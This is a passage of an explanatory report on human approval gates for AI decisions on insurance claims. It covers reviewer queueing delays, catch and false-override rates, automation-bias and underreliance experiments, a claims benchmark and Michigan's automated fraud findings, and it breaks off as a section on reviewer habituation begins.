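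Green and the EDPS both favor testing, which is also the most practical answer to the objection. The EDPS describes how airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real luggage, and screeners learn at once whether they spotted them. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. An insurer could likewise plant wrong recommendations in the queue and measure the share that its reviewers correct. SB 1120 requires plans to review their software's performance periodically, but it does not require a comparable test of the people who approve the denials.

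## How waiting time builds up at the gate

A claim can wait days for a review that takes minutes, because the reviewer has other claims to review first. Hammer's *Reengineering Work* (1990) cites an insurer's estimate that an application for cover spent 22 days in process while staff worked on it for 17 minutes.

Some of this waiting comes from passing files between people. At Mutual Benefit Life, an application could go through 30 steps and 19 people in five departments, and processing usually took 5 to 25 days. The company then gave each application to one case manager with software support, and according to Hammer the average fell to between 2 and 5 days. An approval gate adds a similar handoff, from the software to the reviewer.

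### Counting the queue

The arrival rate is the number of claims that reach the gate in an hour. The service rate is the number a reviewer could finish in an hour if claims were always waiting, so ten-minute reviews give a service rate of 6. The reviewer's utilization is the arrival rate divided by the service rate.

Little's law connects the size of a queue to the time people spend in it:

- average number of claims at the gate = arrival rate × average time each claim spends there

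If an insurer has 600 claims at the gate, and 120 arrive and 120 leave each working day, the average claim spends five working days there, even if each review takes four minutes.

The law is named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961. In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, Little (2011) explains that it works because each claim adds to the total waiting time for as long as it is in the queue, so that total gives both the average wait and the average number of claims waiting. Suppose 100 claims pass through the gate in a 40-hour week and spend a total of 500 hours there. The average claim spends 5 hours at the gate (500 ÷ 100), and an average of 12.5 claims are there at once (500 ÷ 40). Claims arrive at a rate of 2.5 an hour, and 2.5 × 5 is 12.5. The law therefore holds whether claims arrive steadily or in bursts, and in whatever order the reviewer takes them.

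It also holds for a week that starts and ends with a backlog, but then the average wait counts only the hours within that week. An insurer with a long backlog could publish a weekly average that is correct in this sense but much shorter than its customers' actual waits.

### One reviewer

Little's law measures a queue that already exists. Predicting one takes assumptions about how claims arrive and how long reviews last. For a single reviewer, the simplest model gives:

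- average time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

Time in the system is the wait plus the review. If five claims arrive an hour and each review takes 10 minutes on average, the service rate is six claims an hour. The average time in the system is then 1 ÷ (6 − 5), or one hour.

*Simple queueing models* (University of Bristol, 2012) gives the derivation. Over a long period, the queue must grow from three claims to four about as often as it shrinks from four to three. The probability of a queue of four is therefore the probability of a queue of three multiplied by the utilization, and the same ratio holds for every other pair of consecutive lengths. With a utilization of five sixths, the average queue is five claims, including the one under review. A new claim therefore takes 60 minutes on average: five ten-minute reviews ahead of it, plus its own.

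Here is the same reviewer under different conditions:

| Situation | Claims reviewed per hour | Minutes per review | Utilization | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 5 | 10 | 83% | 60 minutes |
| AI prepares the file | 5 | 4 | 33% | 6 minutes |
| Volume rises | 14 | 4 | 93% | 60 minutes |
| Reviews slow slightly | 14 | 4.5 | 105% | Grows without limit |
| Only 30% of the 14 need review | 4.2 | 10 | 70% | 33 minutes |

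AI preparation cuts the review by 6 minutes and the average time in the system by 54 minutes, because each claim also waits for fewer and shorter reviews ahead of it. But if volume then rises to 14 claims an hour, the average returns to 60 minutes. A reviewer's volume can rise this much even if the insurer receives no more claims. Three manual reviewers together used to handle nearly 14 claims an hour, so an insurer that replaced them with one reviewer would give that person roughly this volume. The time saved would lower the insurer's staff costs, but its customers would wait as long as before.

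At that point the reviewer has almost no slack. If reviews take 4.5 minutes instead of 4, the reviewer can finish only 13.3 claims an hour while 14 arrive. The backlog grows by about 27 claims in a 40-hour week. After ten weeks it holds about 267 claims, or 20 hours of reviewing, and a new claim waits two and a half working days for review. Even if arrivals matched capacity, the queue would keep growing, though more slowly, because a reviewer can't use quiet hours to work on claims that haven't arrived yet.

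The formula assumes that claims arrive at random, one at a time and independently of each other, at a rate that doesn't change during the day. It also assumes that review times vary widely. With an average of 10 minutes, about 39% of reviews would take less than 5 minutes and about 5% would take more than half an hour. The reviewer is assumed to take claims in order and never stop while any are waiting, and no claimant is assumed to give up.

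In *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, a chapter about hospitals, Linda Green considers random arrivals a good approximation for emergency calls and customer service lines, but she is more doubtful that the arrival rate is constant. Home insurance claims in ordinary weather probably resemble emergency calls. The assumption of random arrivals fails completely when a hospital uploads a day's requests at 5 p.m.

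The model also predicts that when the average is 60 minutes, half of all claims finish within about 42 minutes and one in twenty takes more than three hours. These times count only working hours, so a claim that arrives at 4:30 p.m. and needs an hour finishes the next morning, or on Monday if it arrives on a Friday.

### Holding only some of the claims

In the last row of the table, the insurer lets software decide 70% of the 14 claims that arrive each hour and sends the other 4.2 to the reviewer. These take 10 minutes each to review because the software has already decided the easy ones. The reviewed claims spend an average of 33 minutes in the system, and if machine time is negligible, the average over all 14 is 10 minutes. That is much faster than when the reviewer checks every claim, even though those reviews take only 4 minutes each.

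The result depends heavily on the share of claims the rule holds. If that share rises from 30% to 40%, 5.6 claims an hour reach a reviewer who can handle 6, and the reviewed claims take 150 minutes instead of 33. At 43%, claims arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them. An insurer therefore needs to check its staffing before adopting a more cautious routing rule, such as conformal abstention.

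An adverse-only gate delays only the claims that the software proposes to refuse or reduce. When the proposal is wrong, claimants wait for money or treatment they were entitled to from the start.

### Uneven cases and larger teams

Two reviewers with the same average review time can have queues of very different lengths if one of them gets a more uneven mix of cases. For a single reviewer with random arrivals, the average wait before the review starts is:

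- average wait = *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here *ρ* is utilization, and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The one-reviewer formula above is the case where *c* equals 1.

In that case, with 14 claims an hour and an average review time of 4 minutes, the average wait is 56 minutes. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, *c* would be zero and the wait would halve to 28 minutes. If nine reviews in ten took 2 minutes and the tenth took 22, the average review would still take 4 minutes, but the wait would rise to 91. A long review delays every claim behind it, and quick reviews don't make up for the delay because the reviewer sometimes has no claims left to review after them.

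This makes average review time a poor guide to how AI affects the queue. If the software speeds up easy files but not hard ones, the average falls but review times vary more, so waiting time improves less than expected.

Larger teams can run closer to full capacity. The reviewer with 14 claims an hour has a 60-minute average. When two such reviewers share a queue of 28 claims an hour, the average falls to 31 minutes. When ten share 140 claims an hour, it falls to about 9 minutes, because one of the ten is usually about to finish. Each reviewer is equally busy in all three cases.

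A single utilization target can therefore mislead. Linda Green applied queueing formulas to 148 maternity units in New York State, which on average filled only 60% of their beds. 117 units had more beds than they needed to meet a professional body's standard of 75% occupancy. Yet 59 units had too few beds to keep the chance of waiting for one below 1%, largely because many units were small.

Splitting a large team into smaller ones can lengthen waits. Linda Green compares a hospital with 100 general beds to one that divides the same 100 among ten specialties, where a patient can wait for a bed in one specialty while beds in another stand empty. Health insurers face the same problem when the law requires a reviewer who is competent in the clinical issues, as California's does. A cancer request may wait while an orthopedic reviewer has nothing to do. Better decisions may justify this, but a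 specialist panel needs more spare capacity than a general one.

### Storms and busy seasons

After a storm, claims arrive together and the steady averages no longer apply. For example, a team might have 100 hours of review time a week and 90 hours of ordinary work. If a storm raises one week's work to 300 hours, the team ends that week with a backlog of 200 hours. The next claim to arrive waits two weeks if the team works in order. Once volume returns to normal, the team has only 10 spare hours a week, so the backlog takes 20 weeks to clear. With 60 hours of ordinary work a week, it would take five.

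Predictable peaks also cause delays. At a maternity unit in Boston, average occupancy rose from about 68% in January to 88% in July. Linda Green estimates that the chance of waiting for a bed rose from almost nothing to about 25%, and would pass 65% on July days with 10% more arrivals than usual. A yearly average hides these differences, so an insurer that sizes its review team on annual volume will have too few reviewers in the weeks when the most customers are waiting for decisions.

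Insurers can review urgent requests first, and the 72-hour limits for urgent prior authorization practically require it. This shortens the wait for urgent patients but lengthens it for others. If both kinds of request take equally long to review, the average wait across all patients stays the same.

### Files that come back

A reviewer who opens a file and finds the contractor's estimate missing has to ask for it and look at the claim again later. The second look takes reviewer time that a count of new claims leaves out.

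When 12 new claims arrive an hour and each review takes 4 minutes on average, a claim spends an average of 20 minutes waiting for review or under review. If 15% of reviews end with the file going back for documents, and returning files have the same chance of going back again, the reviewer faces about 14.1 reviews an hour and that average rises to 80 minutes. This excludes the days the claimant takes to find the estimate. At 20%, the reviewer faces 15 reviews an hour, which is the most one person can do, and the queue never reaches a stable length.

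Getting complete files may therefore help more than reviewing them faster. Ford found something similar in its accounts department in the 1980s, where, according to Hammer, clerks spent most of their time on cases in which the purchase order, delivery record and invoice disagreed. Ford stopped using invoices and paid on delivery, and it needed 75% fewer staff where it did so. Claims software could help by checking for missing documents before a file joins the queue. The insurer would still have to count the time claimants spend supplying them, or its figures would leave out that part of the delay.

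### When faster drafting lengthens the wait

Mistakes that the reviewer misses also come back as complaints and corrections, which tend to take longer to handle than a missing document. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) built a queueing model around this problem in *Queue & AI*. They name insurance claims as a possible application, though their numbers are illustrative and don't come from any insurer.

In the model, a single team has a fixed amount of attention and tasks arrive at random. People either do a task by hand or review an AI draft, which takes none of their time to produce. Longer review catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and some errors may escape however long the review lasts. An escaped error can return to the same team as extra work. The human time spent on an AI-assisted task is therefore the time for review plus any later repair.

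In the main example, manual work takes an hour per task and varies little. With AI, each review takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and adds an average of 2.3 hours of work. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51. But most tasks now take 30 minutes while a few take several hours, and this unevenness lengthens the queue. When tasks arrive at a rate of one every two hours, the average wait before anyone starts a task rises from 33 minutes to 42.

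Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. With *t* for the average human time per task, and H and A for the manual and AI-assisted routes, AI shortens the wait only if:

- (1 + *c*²_A) ÷ (1 + *c*²_H) < (*t*_H ÷ *t*_A)² × (1 − *ρ*_A) ÷ (1 − *ρ*_H)

The left side is how much more uneven the work becomes. The right side is how much extra unevenness the time saving can offset, and it grows as the manual team gets closer to full capacity. In the example, the two sides are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour, and above that rate AI shortens the average wait. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it cuts the wait from nearly five hours to about three. AI therefore helps the queue most when the team is close to full capacity, and can lengthen it when the team has time to spare.

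The example is less alarming than it looks, however, because the wait doesn't include the work itself. At one task every two hours, the wait plus the work comes to about 93 minutes on either route. The AI route is never more than about a minute slower overall at any arrival rate in the example. The difference becomes substantial only when errors are rarer and take longer to repair. If errors escaped in 5% of cases and each took seven hours to repair, the average human time would still be 51 minutes, but the whole process would take about 131 minutes instead of 93. A wrongly refused claim that ends up with lawyers might well be such an error.

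The model also predicts that reviewers will check less when they are busy. Time spent on one draft delays every task behind it, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm of a missed error will examine a draft only if it looks risky enough:

- lowest risk worth checking = cost of an hour of reviewer time ÷ (loss from an escaped error × speed at which review removes errors)

As the queue lengthens, each hour of checking delays more drafts, so this threshold rises. In one illustration, Bartolucci and Vivo keep the arrival rate fixed but make risky drafts more common, and the threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong, which would have received about half an hour of checking before the change, now gets none.

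This is a deduction about a reviewer who can estimate risks and costs, and the study observed no real reviewers. A professional who must by law decide every medical denial can't formally skip any, although a quick look may be enough to record a decision. Still, the argument doesn't assume that the reviewer is lazy or biased, so skipping reviews is harder to fix with training.

Routing tasks through AI helps an overloaded team only if review and repair together take less human time than doing the task by hand. With the main example's figures, a team receiving 1.1 tasks an hour can keep up only if it routes at least 61% of them through AI. At 1.2 tasks an hour, it can't keep up even if it routes all of them through AI.

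The insurer has to count the work of correcting wrong decisions, whichever department does it. If complaints go to a separate appeals department, the review team's figures will look better than those for the whole company. If a patient gives up after a wrong denial, no one corrects it, so the mistake makes the process look faster.

### Capping the reviewer's load

If too much work makes reviewers careless, an organization could limit how much work reaches them. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets people submit far more than anyone can read. The number of submissions times the review time each one needs must stay within the hours reviewers have. Hiring helps only for a while if submissions keep compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling the staff would absorb the increase for 2.6 years.

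Under the proposal, the institution fixes the total review time, for example at 100 hours a week, and sets it below the workload at which errors start to rise. Unfinished work carries over:

- next week's backlog = this week's backlog + hours of work arriving − 100, or zero if that is negative

This protects the reviewers' attention, but it doesn't limit the backlog. If 110 hours of prior authorization requests arrive each week and the reviewers can handle 100, the backlog grows by 10 hours a week. After ten weeks, a new request waits a week before anyone opens it, which uses up the seven-day federal limit for a standard decision.

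To keep the queue short as well, the institution has to restrict what enters it. Naito suggests limits per person and a score based on things a computer can count, such as length and number of references. Anyone submitting over the limit would have to give up time, possibly hours of waiting at an office that checks identity. Naito offers that last idea only to show that the requirements can be met and doesn't recommend adopting it as it stands. In simulations, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but all the inputs were assumptions. The advantage mostly disappeared if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years.

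Naito acknowledges that the burden of waiting would fall hardest on people with disabilities, people far from an office and people in poorer countries, and that urgent cases would need a separate queue. The defense is that an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway, by reading carelessly, and that people can at least see and challenge an open queue. That is a fair argument for patents, where an applicant can keep the original filing date during the wait, but a patient waiting for surgery has no comparable protection.

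The proposal only partly fits insurance. Policyholders can't produce losses such as burst hoses at will, although a hospital using AI could send many more requests and appeals than before. Limiting how many valid claims customers may file would also deny them coverage they paid for.

But an insurer, unlike a patent office, can cap reviews without making claimants wait. It could pay the smallest claims in the overflow without review, or stop requiring prior authorization for services it nearly always approves. In the example above, the extra 10 hours a week amount to 60 ten-minute reviews. Automatically approving those 60 requests each week would hold the queue steady, and the insurer would bear the cost of any mistakes.

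## How many errors reviewers catch and how many they add

If an insurer pays small claims without review, all of the software's errors take effect. Reviewers can correct some of those errors, but they can also change right recommendations to wrong ones. Review raises the error rate if they add more errors than they correct. When the software is accurate, reviewers don't have to be very bad for this to happen, because most of the recommendations they see are already right.

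### When review lowers the error rate

The error rate after review is *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is again the software's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Without review it would be *e*, so review helps only if:

- *c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the software gets 5% of recommendations wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of those errors but wrongly change 1% of the correct recommendations. Of 10,000 claims, 500 start out wrong. Reviewers fix 200 and add 95, which leaves 395 wrong decisions, or 3.95%.

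If better software gets only 2% of 10,000 claims wrong, 200 claims start out wrong. If the reviewers still catch 40% of these errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct recommendations, they fix 80 errors and add 196. That leaves 316 claims wrong, or 3.16%, compared with 200 if the insurer had used the software without review.

When the software errs 2% of the time, it makes 49 right recommendations for every wrong one, so even a low false override rate can add more errors than reviewers catch. Reviewers who catch 40% of errors break even if they wrongly change 2.1% of right recommendations when the software errs 5% of the time, but only 0.8% when it errs 2% of the time. As the software improves, reviewers have to become more reluctant to change its answers.

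An insurer can check the condition without knowing *e*. The left side is the share of all claims on which an override corrected a wrong recommendation, and the right side is the share on which an override overturned a right one. An independent checker can recheck only the overridden claims and see which kind of override is more common. Planting wrong recommendations in the queue measures the reviewers' catch rate, but not how often they overturn right recommendations.

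### Weighing refusals against payments

The formula counts every error equally, but a wrongful payment costs the insurer money, while a wrongful refusal can prevent a patient from having an operation. The table shows the same two cases with a wrongful refusal counted as ten times as bad as a wrongful payment. The split between the two kinds of error is invented.

| 10,000 claims | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | All errors | Weighted harm |
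|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, software alone | 100 | 400 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 5% errors, after review | 155 | 240 | 395 | 1,790 |
| 2% errors, software alone | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 2% errors, after review | 76 | 240 | 316 | 1,000 |

Both verdicts reverse when we measure harm instead of counting errors. In the first case, the reviewers are suspicious, and all 95 errors they add are refusals. Errors fall by a fifth, but harm rises by more than a quarter. In the second case, the reviewers are lenient. They turn 180 correct refusals into payments and only 16 correct payments into refusals, and errors rise while harm falls.

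The first reversal happens once a wrongful refusal counts about three times as much as a wrongful payment, and the second at about six times. The insurer bears the cost of wrongful payments, while patients bear most of the harm from wrongful refusals, so they could reasonably disagree about whether the same reviewers help. An adverse-only gate, where reviewers see only the AI's refusals, removes part of the problem because reviewers can add wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals.

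### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers plant the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

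When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 45.5%. These are the catch rates in the formula. When the suggestion was right, the two groups rated 79.7% and 82.3% correctly, so both turned roughly a fifth of the right suggestions into errors. At those rates, if 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group would get about 38% of mammograms wrong and the very experienced group about 29%, compared with 30% from accepting every suggestion.

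AI training doesn't seem to prevent reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

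That average includes the three cases without planted errors. If the doctors did equally well on those, they lost about 28 points on the other three. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

A warning may help reviewers catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI use faced a similar test with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the planted errors may have been unusually easy for the other models to spot, and a mistake that all the models tend to make would get a green rating.

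The way software handles corrections also affects how many errors reviewers catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A claims system creates a similar obstacle if it accepts an approval with one click but requires a written reason for an override. The ICO sensibly wants organisations to log the reasons for overrides, but this could lower the catch rate unless approving also takes some effort.

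### Rejecting right advice

People also reject correct machine advice. At an approval step, this undue distrust can do more harm than automation bias because most recommendations are correct.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people claim benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. The researchers wrote the chatbot's suggestions in advance, so they could set its accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

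Caseworkers without a chatbot's suggestions answered 49% of questions correctly, while those with suggestions that were at least 96% accurate answered 76% correctly. They would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. If they had been reviewing the chatbot's answers at an approval gate, they would have raised the error rate from at most 4% to 24%. On the hard questions, caseworkers scored only 65% even when every suggestion was right.

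Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers in the experiment also followed bad advice, and on easy questions a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. The experiment probably exaggerates both problems. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas an adjuster has the policy and the file at hand, and 37% of participants failed an attention check.

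The pattern holds in other fields. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and the risk of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was right and a person had disagreed, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, the person kept the right answer 80% of the time.

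People may be reluctant to give up an answer they have already settled on. At an approval gate, the reviewer usually sees the recommendation first, which might make automation bias the greater danger. But the caseworkers saw the chatbot's suggestions alongside the questions and still rejected many correct ones, so the order can't fully explain why people reject good advice.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person decide each case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, the decision stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. In simulations with the same data, this was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It would be expensive for an insurer because the first person decides every case unaided, so the AI saves no review time, and a second person had to step in on 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method also did about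 12 points worse than ordinary advice, since people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. This is a serious drawback if those mistakes are wrongful refusals.

One experiment provides both rates used in the formula. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. The AI's advice was wrong on a quarter of the listings. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of all trials, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They corrected 39% of the AI's errors but overrode 28% of its right answers, so the error rate rose from 25% to 36%.

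To help participants, the researchers showed some of them separate assessments based on the photos and on the car's specifications, and showed some of them written explanations. Participants who saw both the assessments and the explanations got 66.9% of decisions right, against 61.8% for those who saw neither. But they improved by agreeing with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their catch rate fell from 44% to 35%.

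Participants were especially persuaded when the photos and the specifications agreed, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. When the two agreed, showing the separate assessments cut the share of AI errors that participants caught from 37.5% to 25%. A claims screen that reports "photos and invoice agree" could have a similar effect on an adjuster. The participants were amateurs judging prices, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to professionals reading a policy.

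### When the reviewer can check the evidence

Courts in Los Angeles provide a more encouraging example that resembles claims work. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can rule for the debt collector by default, but its staff must first check the file against a list of legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a system that reads these files, which average about 55 pages (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). For each requirement, the system recommends a finding on whether it is satisfied and quotes the lines it relies on.

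The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the AI system. Those with the AI were 5.3 points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they did one to three points better than the AI alone, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The students had up to ten minutes a case, while court staff average about four, so a busy court might not get the same result.

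Manual review was a low standard to meet. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

Citations worked less reliably for doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each on their own. They could then change each answer after seeing the one given by CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

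When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no citation supporting CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so the second group may just contain harder questions. On the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations, the published figures imply that CORA alone was right about 88% of the time, more often than the physicians were with its help.

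The two kinds of citation may not be equally useful for checking the AI's answer. If the AI quotes a last payment date of December 4, 2022, a student can open the cited page and see whether the date is there. But a dermatology textbook can be genuine and relevant and still not show which disease the patient has.

An adjuster can quickly check a quoted deductible or invoice total, but a quoted sentence about water damage doesn't settle whether the stain behind a washing machine is old. If citations help reviewers mainly by making answers quick to check, they should help more with questions like the deductible than with questions like the age of the stain.

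### Compared with people or software working alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). The combination did better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

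Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a pipeline of AI agents that finds new studies of generative AI and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself.

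The choice of comparison matters as much for an approval gate's accuracy as for its speed. A gate will probably lead to fewer errors than manual work if the AI is reasonably accurate. But the average experimental result gives an insurer no reason to assume that adding a human reviewer to full automation improves accuracy, particularly when the software is already more accurate than the insurer's staff. The experiments vary enormously, however, and very few resemble an adjuster reviewing a claim file.

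The newer analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. That fits the used-car experiment, in which explanations raised accuracy by making people agree more with an AI that was usually right. People and AI together also did better when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both results as exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways. Still, the second result suggests dividing the work on a claim between the person and the AI instead of having the person check everything the AI does.

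### How often experts agree on a claim

Measuring any of these error rates requires someone to know the right answer. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, shows to what extent the right answer is known in insurance. It contains 3,780 artificial claim files for car, property and health insurance, based on real claim materials and policy rules. Insurance experts defined the logic for deriving a reference answer from each file's facts.

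The test assesses a claim at several levels. The lowest level covers single rules, such as whether the customer answered the insurer's questions truthfully. The next covers three broader questions: whether the contract and claimant qualify, what happened and why, and whether the policy covers it. The highest covers whether to pay and how much. Six AI models took the whole test, and four claims experts worked through about a tenth of it without seeing the reference answers.

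| What had to be right | Six AI models | Four claims experts |
|---|---|---|
| A single rule | 87% to 95% | 94% |
| Every rule in the file | 15% to 37% | 92% |
| What happened and why | 70% to 76% | 98% |
| Whether to pay | 74% to 80% | 97% |
| The amount | 48% to 73% (with the decision to pay) | 96% |

The best models judged single rules about as well as the experts, but their mistakes were spread over so many files that few had none. They did worst on medical claims, where they got the decision to pay right in only 65% to 74% of cases. When the researchers changed a fact to reverse the correct answer to one of the broader questions, models that had answered the original file correctly got the changed version wrong 29% to 40% of the time.

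The models made errors in at least a fifth of payment decisions, so review clearly has room to help. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, reviewers who catch only 40% of its errors still reduce the total number of errors, provided they change less than 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. However, three of the six models are lightweight "Flash" versions, and stronger models might well make fewer errors.

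In 48% to 67% of all files, depending on the model, at least one rule judgment was wrong although the decision to pay was right. The models answered each level separately, so those mistakes didn't necessarily affect the decision. But an adjuster who reverses the AI's decision because of a mistake in its reasoning could easily make a correct decision wrong.

All six models did worst on the question of what happened and why, while the experts did best on it. This suggests that an insurer could have the adjuster decide the cause of the loss and use software to check the contract and do the calculations.

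The experts worked in two pairs, and the members of each pair agreed on about 91% of their yes-or-no judgments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82 for one pair and 0.81 for the other. Experts would probably disagree more on real claim files, because those have missing and conflicting documents and the artificial files mostly don't.

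Auditors' own mistakes limit how precisely an insurer can measure its reviewers. Suppose the software gets 2% of payment decisions wrong and the auditor who checks it gets 3% wrong, as these experts did. If their mistakes are unrelated, the audit will show an error rate of about 5%, and most of those apparent errors will be the auditor's own. An increase from 2% before review to 3.16% after it would be hard to detect.

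Rechecking only the overridden claims has the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because reviewers are likely to override the claims on which experts disagree. For the Los Angeles study, Worledge and colleagues had three people label every requirement and used the majority label. An insurer could do the same for a sample of claims, but this would triple the auditing work.

### Michigan's fraud findings

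Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to find fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits and to impose penalties. The software made many of the findings alone, while staff had some part in others. The state later rechecked both groups, which allows a rare real-world comparison of fully automated findings with those that involved staff.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency rechecked 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and nobody had appealed. The final figures are in its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

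| How the agency reached the finding | Cases rechecked | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier, higher figure of 93% for the computer-only cases comes from a partial review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had checked 22,427 of these cases by January 2017 and overturned 20,965.

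The two groups probably differed from the start, so the comparison doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate. According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), cases in the second group involved both staff and contact with the claimant. Claimants who replied may have had different cases from those who never did, and their replies could also have corrected mistakes that no investigator would have found in the file.

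Both counts also cover only findings of fraud, so they leave out any error an investigator caught by clearing someone. The investigators' catch rate could therefore have been high or low. The review also excluded 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. And a referral "for further review or action" doesn't mean that a person had to approve every penalty before it took effect, as an approval gate would require.

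Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The fraud findings were still wrong, and the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Even with these caveats, 44% is a very poor result for cases that had gone to an investigator. An interim release, the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the main reason. It covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a worker's wages for a whole quarter over all its weeks. Someone who worked for the first half of the quarter and claimed benefits in the second would then appear to have earned wages while claiming.

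The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, so some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence. Another 15% followed new information from the claimant, and in 7.5% the information had reached the agency after the original decision.

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. It later made the change part of a legal settlement, described in the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). But human review doesn't catch an error in the rules reviewers have to apply. Averaging was the agency's own practice, so an investigator who followed it would have confirmed the computer's mistake.

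## How volume and repetition change the reviewer's work

Reviewers can also miss mistakes because they have stopped examining cases carefully. They still sign each decision but spend less time checking it, sometimes only a few seconds. This can happen because they have seen a long run of correct recommendations. Often, though, the employer has made checking difficult or risky, for instance by setting a quota or penalizing staff who disagree with the software.

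### Months of reviewing the same software

Detailed data on repetition come from programming, where AI agents write changes to a program and a person decides whether to accept them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed such changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, over seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten changes, and together they submitted 11,429 reviews.

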